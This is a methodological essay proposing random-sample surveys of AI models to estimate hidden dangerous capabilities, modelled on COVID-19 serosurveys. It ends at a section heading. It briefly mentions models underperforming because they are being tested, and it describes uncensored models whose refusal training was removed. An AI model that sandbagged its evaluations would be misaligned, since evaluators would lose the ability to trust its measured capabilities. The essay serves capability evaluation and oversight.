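# Estimating hidden dangerous capabilities in deployed AI models by random sampling, as serosurveys estimate undetected infections

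## How serosurveys count infections that were never reported

A serosurvey estimates how many people in a population have had an infection by testing blood from a sample of them for antibodies, whether or not they ever felt ill. Antibodies are proteins that the immune system makes against a particular germ. They usually stay in the blood for months after the germ has gone, so the test can detect past infections that no doctor saw. The result is an estimate of prevalence, the share of a defined population that has a trait at a given time. Researchers ran many serosurveys early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when official case counts missed a large but unknown number of infections.

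Counts of dangerous AI models have a similar gap. Developers and outside testers check some models for the ability to help a person cause serious harm, for instance with a chemical weapon, but check others only lightly or not at all. The number of models known to have such an ability therefore depends partly on who tested which models. Testing a random sample of models much more thoroughly than usual might show how many dangerous ones the usual tests miss. Whether it would depends on how much of what makes a serosurvey work also holds for AI models.

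### Why case counts fall short

An infection enters the official count only if the infected person gets a test and the test detects the virus. *Understanding the Challenges and Uncertainties of Seroprevalence Studies for SARS-CoV-2* (McConnell, Hickey et al., 2021) describes how both steps missed infections in Ireland. Early in the epidemic, Irish health services largely reserved tests for people with two or more typical symptoms, healthcare workers and high-risk groups. The standard test, PCR, checks a swab for the virus's genetic material. It works only while a person is shedding virus, and by one estimate it detects at most 67% of current infections.

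If N people live in a country and a share p of them have had the infection, the number of confirmed cases is roughly

C = N × p × t × d

where t is the chance that an infected person gets a test, and d is the chance that the test then detects the infection. (The formula ignores false positives, which are rare with PCR.) Health officials know C and N. To work back to p they also need t and d, and t is the harder of the two, because it depends on who felt ill, who asked for a test and how many tests there were that month.

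The share of infections that become confirmed cases can change greatly between waves, as it did in Spain. In the first wave, doctors gave PCR tests mainly to patients with moderate or severe symptoms, according to *Esta semana comienza la cuarta ronda del estudio nacional de seroprevalencia ENE-COVID* (2020), a statement from the Instituto de Salud Carlos III (ISCIII), the public health institute that directed the country's serosurvey. ISCIII's *Estudio ENE-COVID* (2020) put the share at one in ten for the first wave and, provisionally, about six in ten for the second. On those figures, a thousand confirmed cases represented some 10,000 infections in the spring and about 1,700 in the autumn. Comparing the waves by confirmed cases alone would therefore overstate the size of the second relative to the first, because testing had improved.

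More testing detects more infections but still misses some. McConnell and colleagues report that in two large Irish hospitals with high rates of staff testing, 39% of the workers who had antibodies had never had a positive PCR result. Pastor-Barriuso, Pérez-Gómez and colleagues (2020) point out in *Infection fatality risk for SARS-CoV-2 in community dwelling population of Spain* that even a health service that diagnosed every person with symptoms would miss asymptomatic infections.

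### What a random sample adds

When a survey team selects people at random, their chance of being tested doesn't depend on whether they feel ill. If everyone selected takes part, the infected share of the sample differs from the infected share of the population only by chance. For a simple random sample of n people, the typical size of this error (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true prevalence. At a prevalence of 5%, this is about 2.2 percentage points in a sample of 100 and 0.07 points in a sample of 100,000.

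A large sample is not necessarily representative. McConnell and colleagues describe a study of blood donors in Manaus, Brazil, which suggested that 76% of the city had been infected by October 2020. That was above most estimates of the level at which an epidemic should die out, but a large outbreak followed within months. Blood donors may have had more infections than their neighbours, though fading immunity and new variants are also possible explanations. An early survey in Santa Clara, California, recruited participants through Facebook advertisements, which raised the worry that people who answer such advertisements differ from people who do not. The researchers in both cases did not know each resident's chance of being sampled, so they could not correct any distortion by calculation alone.

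People need not have equal chances of being sampled, as long as those chances are known. If a team samples one resident in 100 in a small province and one in 1,000 in a large one, each person tested in the small province represents 100 people and each person tested in the large one represents 1,000. The team uses these numbers as weights and estimates prevalence as a weighted average, dividing the total weight of everyone who tests positive by the total weight of everyone tested.

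### Spain's national survey

Spain's survey, ENE-COVID, followed this scheme closely. The designers divided the country into strata by crossing its 52 provinces and autonomous cities with four classes of municipality size. They then drew 1,500 census tracts, giving each tract a chance proportional to its size, and picked 24 households at random in each one (de la Cámara, Fernández de Larrea-Baz and colleagues, 2025, *Influenza Vaccination Coverage and Determinants of New Vaccinations During the COVID-19 Pandemic*). If size means the number of households, a tract twice as large is twice as likely to enter the sample, but each household in it is then half as likely to be among the 24, so every household in a stratum has the same overall chance of selection. The field teams invited everyone who lived in the selected households.

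*Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain (ENE-COVID)* (Pollán et al., 2020) reported the first round of a national survey, which ran from 27 April to 11 May 2020. It covered 61,075 people, three quarters of those the survey teams reached. A finger-prick test gave a prevalence of 5.0% (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 5.4%), and a laboratory test on blood samples gave 4.6%. Because both tests can be wrong, the paper also gave a range, from the 3.7% of people who were positive on both tests to the 6.2% who were positive on at least one. Prevalence varied from under 3% in coastal areas to more than 10% around Madrid.

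Between 21.9% and 35.8% of the people who tested positive had noticed no symptoms, depending on how Pollán and colleagues combined the two tests. Pérez-Gómez, Pastor-Barriuso and colleagues (2021), in *ENE-COVID nationwide serosurvey served to characterize asymptomatic infections*, later estimated the share at 28.7%, using the laboratory results of 2,669 positive participants from all three spring rounds. These figures rely on people's memory of nine symptoms, some as ordinary as a headache or a cough. Johns Hopkins' *Prevalence of SARS-CoV-2 in Spain (ENE-COVID)*, a digest of the Lancet paper, advises caution for that reason.

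Most of the infections missing from the official figures were in people who had felt ill but had not been able to get a test or had not sought one. Among participants who had symptoms and were positive on both antibody tests, only 19.5% reported ever having had a PCR test. An antibody survey detects these infections as well as those without symptoms, without having to distinguish between them.

### Counting only people without a diagnosis

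In *Undiagnosed SARS-CoV-2 seropositivity*, Kalish, Klumpp-Thomas and colleagues (2021) enrolled only US adults who had never been diagnosed with COVID-19. Most of them pricked a finger at home and posted the dried blood to a laboratory. Of the 8,058 people analyzed, 304 (3.8%) had antibodies. Weighting the sample to match the national population raised the estimate to 4.6%, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.5%.

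From this share the team estimated that 4.8 undiagnosed infections had occurred for every diagnosed one (interval 2.8 to 6.8), or 16.8 million on top of the 3.5 million recorded by July 2020. If D people in a population of N have a diagnosis and a share u of the rest have antibodies, there are u × (N − D) undiagnosed infections, and dividing by D gives the number of undiagnosed infections per diagnosed one. Kalish and colleagues used a version of this calculation that followed daily population and case counts over the study period.

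The sample was not random, because it was drawn from more than 460,000 people who volunteered after a press release. The team filled quotas from that pool so that the mix of region, age, sex, race, ethnicity and urban or rural residence matched the census. The quotas did not cover education, and 83% of the final sample had a college degree, against 28% of the population. The team used weighting to correct for this and several other differences, and acknowledged that a nonrandom sample of volunteers can carry selection bias. They also argued that random surveys often get such low response rates that their advantage is in doubt. That criticism is fair for many surveys but weaker for ENE-COVID, where about two thirds of eligible people took part.

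A second caution is that undiagnosed infections may still have caused symptoms. Kalish and colleagues selected people who had no diagnosis, and in the spring of 2020 many sick people had none. The paper is in places worded as if all these infections were asymptomatic, which the study's design cannot show.

### The same question about AI models

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a file of numbers called weights. Training on large amounts of data produces the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a smaller and more specialised dataset. This changes the weights and so produces a new model. Developers release models in two main ways. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, run them and fine-tune them. A company with a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers and lets people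 use the model through a website or a programming interface. A deployed model, here, is a set of weights that people outside its development team can use in either way.

Hugging Face, a website where people publish models, hosts more than two million of them, according to *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (2026). Very few can have been examined closely for danger, because a thorough dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help someone do serious harm, takes work. *FUSE* (2026), a recent evaluation in the chemical and biological domain, covers 12 commercial models. It separately measures a model's knowledge, how often harmful requests are blocked, and how harmful the answers are when the model complies. The model may refuse a request in words, or a filter in the surrounding service may silently drop it. In the most extreme case, filters dropped 78.6%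 of requests, and an outsider could mistake a model filtered that heavily for an incapable one.

Routine evaluation here means the standard tests a model normally receives before or after release, if it receives any. The quantity that corresponds to the American survey is the share of models that a deeper test would find capable, among deployed models that passed routine evaluation or never had one. These two groups correspond to the infections missing from Spain's figures, some of which were tested for and not found, and the rest never tested for. The calculation leaves out models that routine evaluation has already flagged, as it left out people with a diagnosis. The deeper test needs a stated method and a stated amount of effort, because a different test would define a different share.

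Suppose routine evaluation has flagged 50 deployed models as capable and left 50,000 unflagged. A team draws 1,000 of the unflagged models at random and tests each one in depth. If 20 turn out to be capable, the estimated share is 2%, or about 1,000 of the 50,000. Routine evaluation would then have missed about 20 capable models for each one it flagged.

### Five premises

That sum relies on the same five premises as a serosurvey.

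1. Every unit can be drawn from a list, with a known chance. ENE-COVID used municipal rolls, which cover nearly everyone. It left out people in care homes, hospitals, prisons and convents, as Gutiérrez-González, García-Solano and colleagues (2023), in *Socio-geographical disparities of obesity and excess weight in adults in Spain*, note. The omission was not trivial. Of 29,137 laboratory-confirmed deaths up to mid-July 2020, an estimated 9,909 were in long-term care facilities, by the figures of Pastor-Barriuso and colleagues. The models missing from a list could likewise be the ones that matter most.

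2. Each unit has the trait or lacks it. Antibody levels are in fact a matter of degree, and a laboratory turns them into a yes or a no by choosing a cut-off. They also fade: 14.4% of the people who were positive in ENE-COVID's first round had no detectable antibodies by the third, according to the survey's final report, ISCIII's *Estudio ENE-COVID* (2020). A model's abilities come in degrees as well, and how much of them appears depends on elicitation, the effort a tester makes to draw them out.

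3. The test's error rates are known. Kalish and colleagues checked their test on 300 blood samples that they knew to be negative and 56 that they knew to be positive. A survey of models would need a stock of models whose true abilities somebody has already established.

4. The surveyor can compute the sampling error. The square-root formula assumes that one person's infection reveals nothing about the next person's. Households break that assumption, and the Spanish analysts allowed for it in their margins of error. Many AI models descend from a common ancestor, which raises the same difficulty.

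5. The share is what a decision needs. In Spain it was. Pastor-Barriuso and colleagues divided 19,228 confirmed deaths outside care facilities by the 2.3 million infections that the survey implied, and got a risk of death of 0.83% per infection, or 1.07% if they counted all excess deaths instead. With only one infection in ten confirmed, dividing by confirmed cases would have given a figure about ten times too high. The survey also told officials that most people had no antibodies even in the worst-hit areas, which Pollán and colleagues took as a reason to keep public health measures in place. A comparable share for AI models would help a government decide how much testing to pay for. It would be of little use to someone who has to decide which particular model to withdraw.

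A flawed sampling list or a wrong assumption about the test's accuracy biases the estimate, and a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more precise. A mistake about the sampling error can leave the estimate itself sound but misstate its uncertainty.

### The case for the analogy

The comparison is worth taking seriously because researchers have long worried that models have abilities nobody has noticed yet. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) observed that large models often have capabilities their designers do not realise at first, and that some are discovered only after release. It recommended that large research groups begin scanning models for capabilities not yet observed. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to judge research approaches in AI reliability and security. Detecting latent harmful abilities drew the most responses (16 people, or 30%), though it ranked seventh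 by promise.

A model's popularity is also a poor guide to its ability, just as symptoms were a poor guide to infection. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* reports tests of more than 2,000 models. It compares versions fine-tuned from the same ancestor, which all cost the same to run. Every family tested had little-used versions that beat the popular ones. In one family of small Qwen models, the best at writing code had few downloads and was well ahead of the standard version. The tests covered ordinary skills and were meant to find the best performers, so they don't show how common dangerous capabilities are. But they show that ability can go unnoticed in a public collection because people test and download what others already use.

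Model size is also an unreliable way to choose which models to test. *Small models, big threats* (2026) collects experiments with models that need little computing power. In one, open language models with as few as 7 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people could tell images made by a much smaller model from real ones only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Persuasion and fake images are much less serious than help with a weapon, but evaluators who tested only the largest models would have missed all of these results.

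A serosurvey also needs a marker that is present even without symptoms, and some dangerous knowledge has a rough equivalent. Companies keep the versions of their models without safeguards private, so outsiders see only the guarded ones. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) works around this with multiple-choice chemistry questions that are related closely enough to dangerous knowledge to be informative but don't set off the safeguards. Three of the models tested, all from 2024, complied with only 10 to 15% of openly dangerous requests, yet refusals of the multiple-choice questions were extremely rare. The scores give a lower bound on what the unguarded model knows, but they don't show whether it could guide a person through a real task, which is harder to measure.

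Open models are easier to survey than people in one respect, because testing them doesn't require the subject's consent. Of the 98,891 people eligible for ENE-COVID's first three rounds, 10,238 could not be reached and 14,926 declined. By contrast, several laboratories can download the same open model and test identical copies as often as they like. Some models will fail to run, which is a kind of non-response, and companies can refuse access to closed models. But for a large part of the population, the surveyors could decide how much effort to put into testing each model.

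A limited search of research preprints found no survey that had drawn deployed models at random and tested them for hidden dangerous capabilities. Two recent studies each use part of the method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the statistics of rare events to one model at a time, estimating how often it gives a harmful answer when the same question may need 10,000 or more attempts to produce one. It samples answers rather than models, so it can't show how many models are dangerous. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) scanned 77,974 models from Hugging Face and flagged 23 as suspicious, or about 3 in 10,000. However, it looked for malicious code hidden in the files, not dangerous abilities in the weights. It selected models by date, keyword and file type, and about 12% of the candidates dropped out because they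 could not be fully run.

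## Which models are in the population and what counts as one

A survey team needs a list of AI models to sample from at random, and it must first decide what counts as one model. This is barely a problem in serosurveys, because each person is one unit and municipal rolls list nearly everyone once. An AI model can exist in thousands of copies, some of them slightly altered, and the prevalence of a dangerous capability can depend heavily on how the team counts them.

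### Five possible units

The obvious unit to count is a set of weights, because the weights largely determine what a model can do. But it isn't always clear when two sets of weights are the same model. *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026) reports that almost every language model that reaches a broad audience is compressed, or quantized. Quantization stores each weight less precisely so that the model needs less memory. Developers often evaluate the full version and assume the result holds for the compressed one.

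Ferrara tested that assumption on several open models. After compression, they still refused harmful requests and still picked the unbiased answer to multiple-choice questions. But when he asked open-ended questions, another AI model judged that about a quarter of the answers contained stereotypes. He was less sure that heavier compression made this worse, because the result depended on which model did the judging. The experiment tested bias, so it doesn't show that compression adds or removes a dangerous capability, but it is still a reason to test some compressed versions alongside their originals before counting the two as one unit.

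The easiest unit to list is a repository, the page on a site such as Hugging Face where somebody publishes a model's files. Every repository has a unique name, and the site can supply all the names. But some repositories hold more than one model, and many hold copies of a model that somebody else published.

A third possibility is to count each hosted service, meaning the weights together with the filters, instructions and tools that a company or private owner puts around them. Filters can hide an ability and tools can extend it, so the same weights might be capable in one service and not in another. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of servers on which people run open models themselves, found that over 48% of the servers advertised that their models could call other software. This unit suits a team that wants to know what a user could obtain today, but the answer can change whenever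 the company adjusts a filter.

The team could also count running copies (one for each computer that has loaded the weights) or queries (single requests from people). Counting queries would show how much of the public's AI use involves models with the dangerous capability. Nobody can measure that share fully. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* points out that open models run on people's own machines, so a comprehensive picture of their use is hard to get.

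### One set of models, three prevalences

Suppose developers have published 100 original models, 10 of which have a dangerous capability. Other people repackage each of those 10 models 40 times and each of the other 90 once, without changing what any of them can do. There are now 590 repositories: the 100 originals, 400 copies of models with the dangerous capability and 90 copies of the others.

By original, prevalence is 10%. By repository, it is 410 out of 590, or 69%. If the ten capable models answer only 2% of all queries, prevalence by use is 2%. All three figures are correct, and a larger sample would not bring them any closer together. They are versions of one weighted average,

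prevalence = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where yᵢ is 1 if original model i is capable and 0 if it isn't. The weight wᵢ is 1 for a count by original, the number of repositories holding the model for a count by repository, and the number of queries it answers for a count by use.

A team can sample in one unit and report in another if it knows how often each model appears on the list. The hard part is working out which repositories are copies of the same model. In the example, each capable original has 41 repositories, and so 41 chances of selection, while each of the others has two. If the team gives every sampled repository of a capable model a weight of 1/41 and every other repository a weight of 1/2, the 410 capable repositories count as 10 models and the other 180 count as 90, so the estimate returns to 10%. Serosurveys make the same correction when they sample a small province more heavily than a large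 one.

The numbers in the example are invented, but real models are also copied unevenly. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) examined "uncensored" models, which are versions of open models from which somebody has removed the trained habit of refusing harmful requests. 10a Labs counted 3,471 originals published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed and repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine per original. That producer accounts for roughly 6% of the originals but 17% of originals and copies together. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used uncensored models, and 109 of them, or 7%, used the same producer's models. It could not identify the base model for 6.3% of the Hugging Face entries.

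The right unit depends on the decision. An agency planning how many models to test would want the share by weights, since testing identical copies adds nothing. A hosting site that has to remove files would want the share by repository. The share by use describes ordinary exposure but could be falsely reassuring about a rare and severe harm, which one user of an obscure model may be enough to cause. For most questions a survey of models might answer, the best starting point is to sample sets of weights, treat plain repackaging as copying, and record downloads and numbers of copies so that the other shares can be estimated.

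### How unevenly people download models

Whether a survey counts models or their use matters a great deal. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed Hugging Face's complete download records from June 2020 to August 2025, which covered 1.88 million models. The 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week were about 0.15% of the total but received 49.6% of all downloads. A larger group of 851,000 models received 97.6%, and the other million or more shared the remaining 2.4%.

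A simple random sample of 1,000 models from that collection would include, on average, one or two of the 2,875 models that receive half of the downloads and nearly 550 of the models that hardly anyone downloads. The sample would give a fair estimate of the share of models with a capability, but almost no information about the most downloaded models.

Downloads are also an imperfect stand-in for use. Automated software repeatedly fetches some old models without anyone using them, so Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Downloads can understate use too. Sokhansanj (2025) points out in *Uncensored AI in the Wild* that a cloud company can download a model once and serve it to any number of customers, and that some repositories hide their download counts. Longpre and colleagues recommend their data for broad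 trends and relative popularity, not for precise figures.

Units are also easy to confuse. Sokhansanj's study covers 8,608 repositories of modified models and reports that the top 5% of providers account for over 60% of downloads. 10a Labs, citing an earlier version of the paper, gives the 60% as a share of models, which would be a different finding.

A list of everything on a public site will also include models that could not have the trait. Many of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face only classify text or recognise objects in pictures. Among the models that Longpre and colleagues examined most closely, those that generate text received about a fifth of downloads in 2025. If half of the models on a list are of kinds that cannot give anyone instructions, including them halves the measured prevalence. Sokhansanj used fixed rules about each repository's name, tags and technical settings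 to select only models that generate text, and kept doubtful cases. A survey would need similar rules, and would have to publish them for anyone to compare its result with another survey's.

### What a public list leaves out

The sampling frame is the list from which a team draws its sample. For open models on Hugging Face the frame is good, because anyone can request the names of all public repositories with a short program. The list needs a date because its contents change. After 10a Labs finished collecting its data, an account that had published 936 repackaged models disappeared from the site. People published about 89 uncensored originals a month before November 2025 and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, so a list a few months old would miss many of the newest models.

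Models elsewhere are harder to list. 10a Labs says its search missed several places, including ModelScope and Gitee (two Chinese platforms), private repositories, self-hosted models and direct downloads. Sokhansanj regards other sites as a small problem because far fewer people use them, and sees no evidence that popularity follows a different pattern there. That may be right about popularity, but dangerous capabilities could still be more common in some places than in others.

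Lists of hosted models are also incomplete. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models through one interface, offered 529 models in October 2025, and Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among them. 10a Labs reports that Venice.ai was meanwhile selling several uncensored models through its own interface. A team that used only OpenRouter's list would have concluded that commercial services offered almost no uncensored models.

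Some models aren't on any list. A company may fine-tune an open model for its own staff, or a person may fine-tune one at home and share it with friends. These models belong to the population because people outside the development team can use them, but a survey team has no way to sample them.

How much the gap matters depends on its size and on what it contains. If the list covers a share c of the population, then

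p = c × p_listed + (1 − c) × p_unlisted

where p is the true prevalence. Suppose the list covers 80% of all deployed models and 2% of the listed ones are capable. If no unlisted model is capable, the overall figure is 1.6%. If all of them are, it is 21.6%. Testing more of the listed models would narrow that range hardly at all.

Serosurveys also leave people out. Spain's excluded care homes and prisons, but epidemiologists can use a census to find roughly how many people live in them. There seems to be no comparable census of private models, so c is unknown and even the wide range above can't be calculated. Researchers should therefore limit the claim to the models on the list.

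### What internet scans can add

Some self-hosted models are visible because their owners leave the servers open to the internet. Ollama is a free program for running open models. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on (Cornelißen, 2026, *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*), but an owner can change a setting to let anyone reach it. Security researchers scan the internet for such servers, and their counts differ greatly.

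Hou, Han and colleagues found 155,423 open Ollama services in April 2025 (*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, 2025). SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 over 293 days. Yet Cisco Talos found only 1,139 in September 2025. The blogger insecurestack repeated the same query in April 2026 and found more than 25,000 (*EU's exposed AI infrastructure*), but attributed part of the rise to the search engine getting better at recognising Ollama. In November 2026 the security company Rapid7 found 7,675, according to Cornelißen.

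These scans did not all measure the same thing. The 293-day total includes every server that ever appeared, 36% of them only once, whereas Rapid7 scanned on one day. A home computer whose internet address changes may also count several times. Broader totals include other software. Hou and colleagues' full count of 320,102 services covers 15 tools, including 24,531 installations of Jupyter Notebook, a general programming tool, and 37,242 of Open WebUI. People often install Open WebUI alongside Ollama, so the count may include the same owner twice. Censys found exposed AI software at 267,915 internet addresses in July 2026, up from 164,088 nine months earlier. But Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, notes that n8n, a program for automating office tasks, made up 113,926 of the 267,915.

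Even a perfect scan would find only the servers that owners had left open, by choice or by mistake, and those owners may run different models from people who protect their servers. Strangers can also add models to an open server, so the models on it may not be the owner's. Rapid7 found signs of outside access on 54.8% of the servers it examined, and on 1,817 of them it found models loaded from a bare IP address.

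The scans are still useful for judging how much a public list misses. SentinelLABS found that most of the servers ran the same few families of open models, with Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 in the top three however it ranked them. If the unit is a set of weights, the public list already includes private copies of public models and misses only privately altered ones. The scans therefore suggest that the list misses fewer models than the number of servers implies, but they don't show how many, because a family name doesn't show whether the owner has fine-tuned the model.

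A survey team could hardly use the list of servers to choose models for testing. Hou and colleagues sampled the services they found, aiming for a margin of error of five percentage points in each category, which requires about 385 services when a category is large. But they sent only brief requests to check security settings. A deep test of a model's abilities would use far more of the owner's computing time, without the owner's consent.

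### Developers who refuse access

A model on the list can go untested because its developer refuses access. Survey researchers call this non-response, as when a person on the municipal roll declines to give blood.

A survey team should rarely be refused access to open models. Some developers "gate" their models, requiring users to accept conditions or share information about themselves before downloading, but a survey team could satisfy most such conditions. Gated models received almost no downloads in 2022 and earlier and about 3.6% of downloads in 2025, according to Longpre and colleagues. Refusals may be more common for closed models, because a thorough test may need a version without filters, which only the company can provide.

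Refusals matter most when they are related to the trait being measured. *How to detect and reduce potential sources of biases in studies* (Accorsi, Qiu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in serosurveys. The estimate comes out too high if people agree to a test because they suspect they have been infected. It comes out too low if unusually cautious people agree, or if people who have been exposed stay away because they don't want a positive result. Surveys of AI models could err in either direction. A company that suspects its model is dangerous has a reason to keep testers out, but the companies most willing to cooperate might be those with large safety teams, and these companies may also have the most capable models.

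Suppose a team asks to test all 40 closed models on the market, gets access to 30, and finds that 3 are capable. The share is 10% among the tested models, but across all 40 it could be anywhere from 7.5%, if none of the ten untested models is capable, to 32.5%, if all of them are. None of this range comes from sampling error, because the team tried to test every model. In a population this small, a few refusals can add more uncertainty than everything else.

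Accorsi and colleagues suggest several remedies. One is to ask both participants and people who decline whether they think they have been infected. A survey of models could ask developers who refuse what their own tests found, though a company that won't allow outside tests may not answer that either. Another is to record basic facts about everyone approached and give more weight to participants who resemble the people who declined. For models, these facts could include size, release date and scores on public tests, which are often available without permission. But the weighting removes the bias only if it includes every characteristic that predicts the trait being measured. A third is to divide the people approached into groups, offer each group a larger reward than the last, and estimate from the trend what the result would be if everyone took part, but with only a few dozen companies the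 groups would be too small.

### Searching by label

Published counts of uncensored models come from searches, not random samples. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, call finding such models on a large scale the biggest barrier to studying them. Uncensored models don't necessarily have dangerous capabilities, since a model that refuses nothing may still know little, but these searches are an example of counting that depends on models being labelled.

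10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything published by 15 producers known for uncensored models. This gave 17,727 candidates. An AI model then sorted them and rejected 30.3% as false matches. The remaining 12,360 repositories were the originals and copies described above, plus 547 merged models and 178 datasets. Nobody checked the sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how many uncensored models the search missed.

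This resembles counting the patients who come to a clinic. Models are in the count largely because somebody chose to advertise them or because a known producer made them. A developer whose fine-tuning had accidentally weakened a model's refusals would have no reason to use the search terms, and anyone who wanted to avoid attention would have reason to avoid them.

The models that are tested least also have the fewest labels. *Learning From the Best* (2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones consistently had longer descriptions, which give a keyword search more text to match. Descriptions are an even worse guide to ability. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* found that more than 90% of the little-used models that outperformed popular ones had no documentation of the skill they were best at.

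Models with these labels do usually behave as labelled. Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models on unsafe requests, and they complied with 80.0% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified models. But testing labelled models can't show how many unlabelled models behave the same way.

Comparing two independent searches can give an estimate of the total number of models, including those neither search found. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. Suppose two teams found 8,000 and 12,000 models, with 6,000 on both lists. The second team found three quarters of the first team's models, so it presumably found about three quarters of all such models, which would put the total near 16,000. The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a model more likely to be on the other. Two searches that rely on similar keywords break this assumption because both miss the models that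 use none of them, and the estimated total will be too low.

A keyword search finds uncensored models far more efficiently than a random draw. Hugging Face hosts about two million models, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about six of the ones that 10a Labs identified. But a random sample can give a rough estimate of how many models the search missed, which the search itself cannot. If a team drew 1,000 models that weren't labeled uncensored and found that five complied as readily as the labeled ones, that would imply about 10,000 more across the site, nearly as many as the search found. The margin of error would be wide, from about 3,000 to 23,000.

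## What it means for a model to hold a latent dangerous capability

A survey team needs a rule for deciding which models on its list have the dangerous capability. In a serosurvey the trait is clear, because a virus either infected a person or didn't, and infection leaves antibodies. A model's ability to help someone build a weapon is harder to define. Testers have to get the model to show the ability, and their success depends on how they ask, what tools they provide, how many attempts they allow and whether they retrain the model first. The definition therefore has to state those conditions.

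### Looking for a trace

A model's weights are the natural place to look for something like an antibody. They don't change while people use the model, so any ability of its own must be stored in them somehow. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a behavioural and an internal definition of a capability. On the behavioural definition, a model f has capability g over a set of inputs A if its outputs there match the ones g requires, written f|_A ≈ g. For instance, a model can add two-digit numbers if it gives the right sum for nearly every pair. On the internal definition, a model can add if it contains a circuit (a group of connected units that together carry out a calculation) that performs addition, even if nothing ever activates that circuit.

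Such a circuit would be a close equivalent of an antibody, but a tester would have to know what to look for. That may be feasible for addition, but guiding a person through making a chemical weapon takes many abilities at once, including recalling chemistry, ordering the steps and working out what went wrong. Finding a circuit for each ability would not show that they work well together. For now, a survey would have to rely mainly on behaviour.

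Completing a hard task shows that a model has the ability, provided the answer was not in the prompt or the training data. Failure is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, since the model may need a better prompt or may be underperforming because it is being tested.

### Capability, tendency, safeguards and uplift

Suppose someone asks a model how to make a nerve agent and gets nothing useful. The model may lack the capability to answer correctly. It may have the capability but tend not to use it, because its developer trained it to refuse. Or it may have produced a correct answer that a safeguard, such as a filter, then removed. Even a correct answer that reaches the user may provide little uplift, which is the extra help a model gives beyond what the user could have found with, for example, a search engine.

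A survey of latent capabilities has to measure what a model can do even when refusals or filters hide it. Training a model to refuse seems mainly to change how it tends to respond rather than what it can do, since people can remove the refusals afterwards, as the makers of uncensored models do.

Uplift is harder to measure than the others. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about biological risks by June 2025. Tests with fixed questions and automatic grading made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models already scored near the maximum on most such tests. A harder test covers troubleshooting virology experiments, and expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

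Ho and Berg did not find strong evidence in these results that a model could enable an amateur to make a bioweapon, though they could not rule it out. Written questions don't test manual laboratory skill or access to equipment, so Ho and Berg regard a low score as reassuring and a high score as ambiguous. Trials that compare people working with and without a model come closer to measuring uplift, but companies disclosed little about theirs. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, the threshold appeared to be five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, and the company did not say whether scores could exceed 100%.

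A survey could test whether each sampled model completes certain tasks, but it could not run a trial with human participants for every model. A positive result would therefore show only that the model completed those tasks. Separate trials on a few models with different scores might then show roughly how much a model with a given score helps people.

### A definition with its conditions stated

A workable definition is that model M has the capability if it reaches threshold T on task set S under elicitation budget B. In symbols,

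y(M) = 1 if max s(M, S, e) ≥ T over all e in B, and 0 otherwise

where e is one way of drawing out the model's performance that the budget allows, and s is the share of the tasks in S that the model then completes.

The budget B covers everything a tester may do: how many tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) each attempt may use, how many attempts the model gets, whether it is told if an answer was right, which tools it has, how much retraining is allowed and which prompting methods the tester may try. The capability is latent if the model reaches T under B but either did not reach T in routine evaluation or never had a routine evaluation.

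Changing S, T or B can change whether a model counts as having the capability. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If T is 20%, that model would lack the capability on the smaller budget and have it on the larger one.

Taking the best result from many methods can also inflate the score by chance. If a tester tries 50 prompts on a short test, the highest score will be partly luck. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another. Repeating each task also helps. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) counted a task as solvable by a model only if the model solved it in at least two independent attempts.

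The European Union's AI Code of Practice suggests a principle for choosing B. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a nonprofit's comparison of companies' practices, the Code requires signatories to match their elicitation to the capabilities of potential misusers and to the model's expected use. The measures it gives as examples include fine-tuning, tools, prompts and the amount of compute.

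On that principle, a tester would retrain an open model, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. For a closed model that doesn't offer fine-tuning, the tester might vary only the prompts and the number of attempts. An open model could then count as capable when a closed model with identical weights did not. This makes sense for estimating present danger, but the figures for open and closed models would measure different traits. Comparing the two groups would also require testing them under the same budget.

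### Four hard cases

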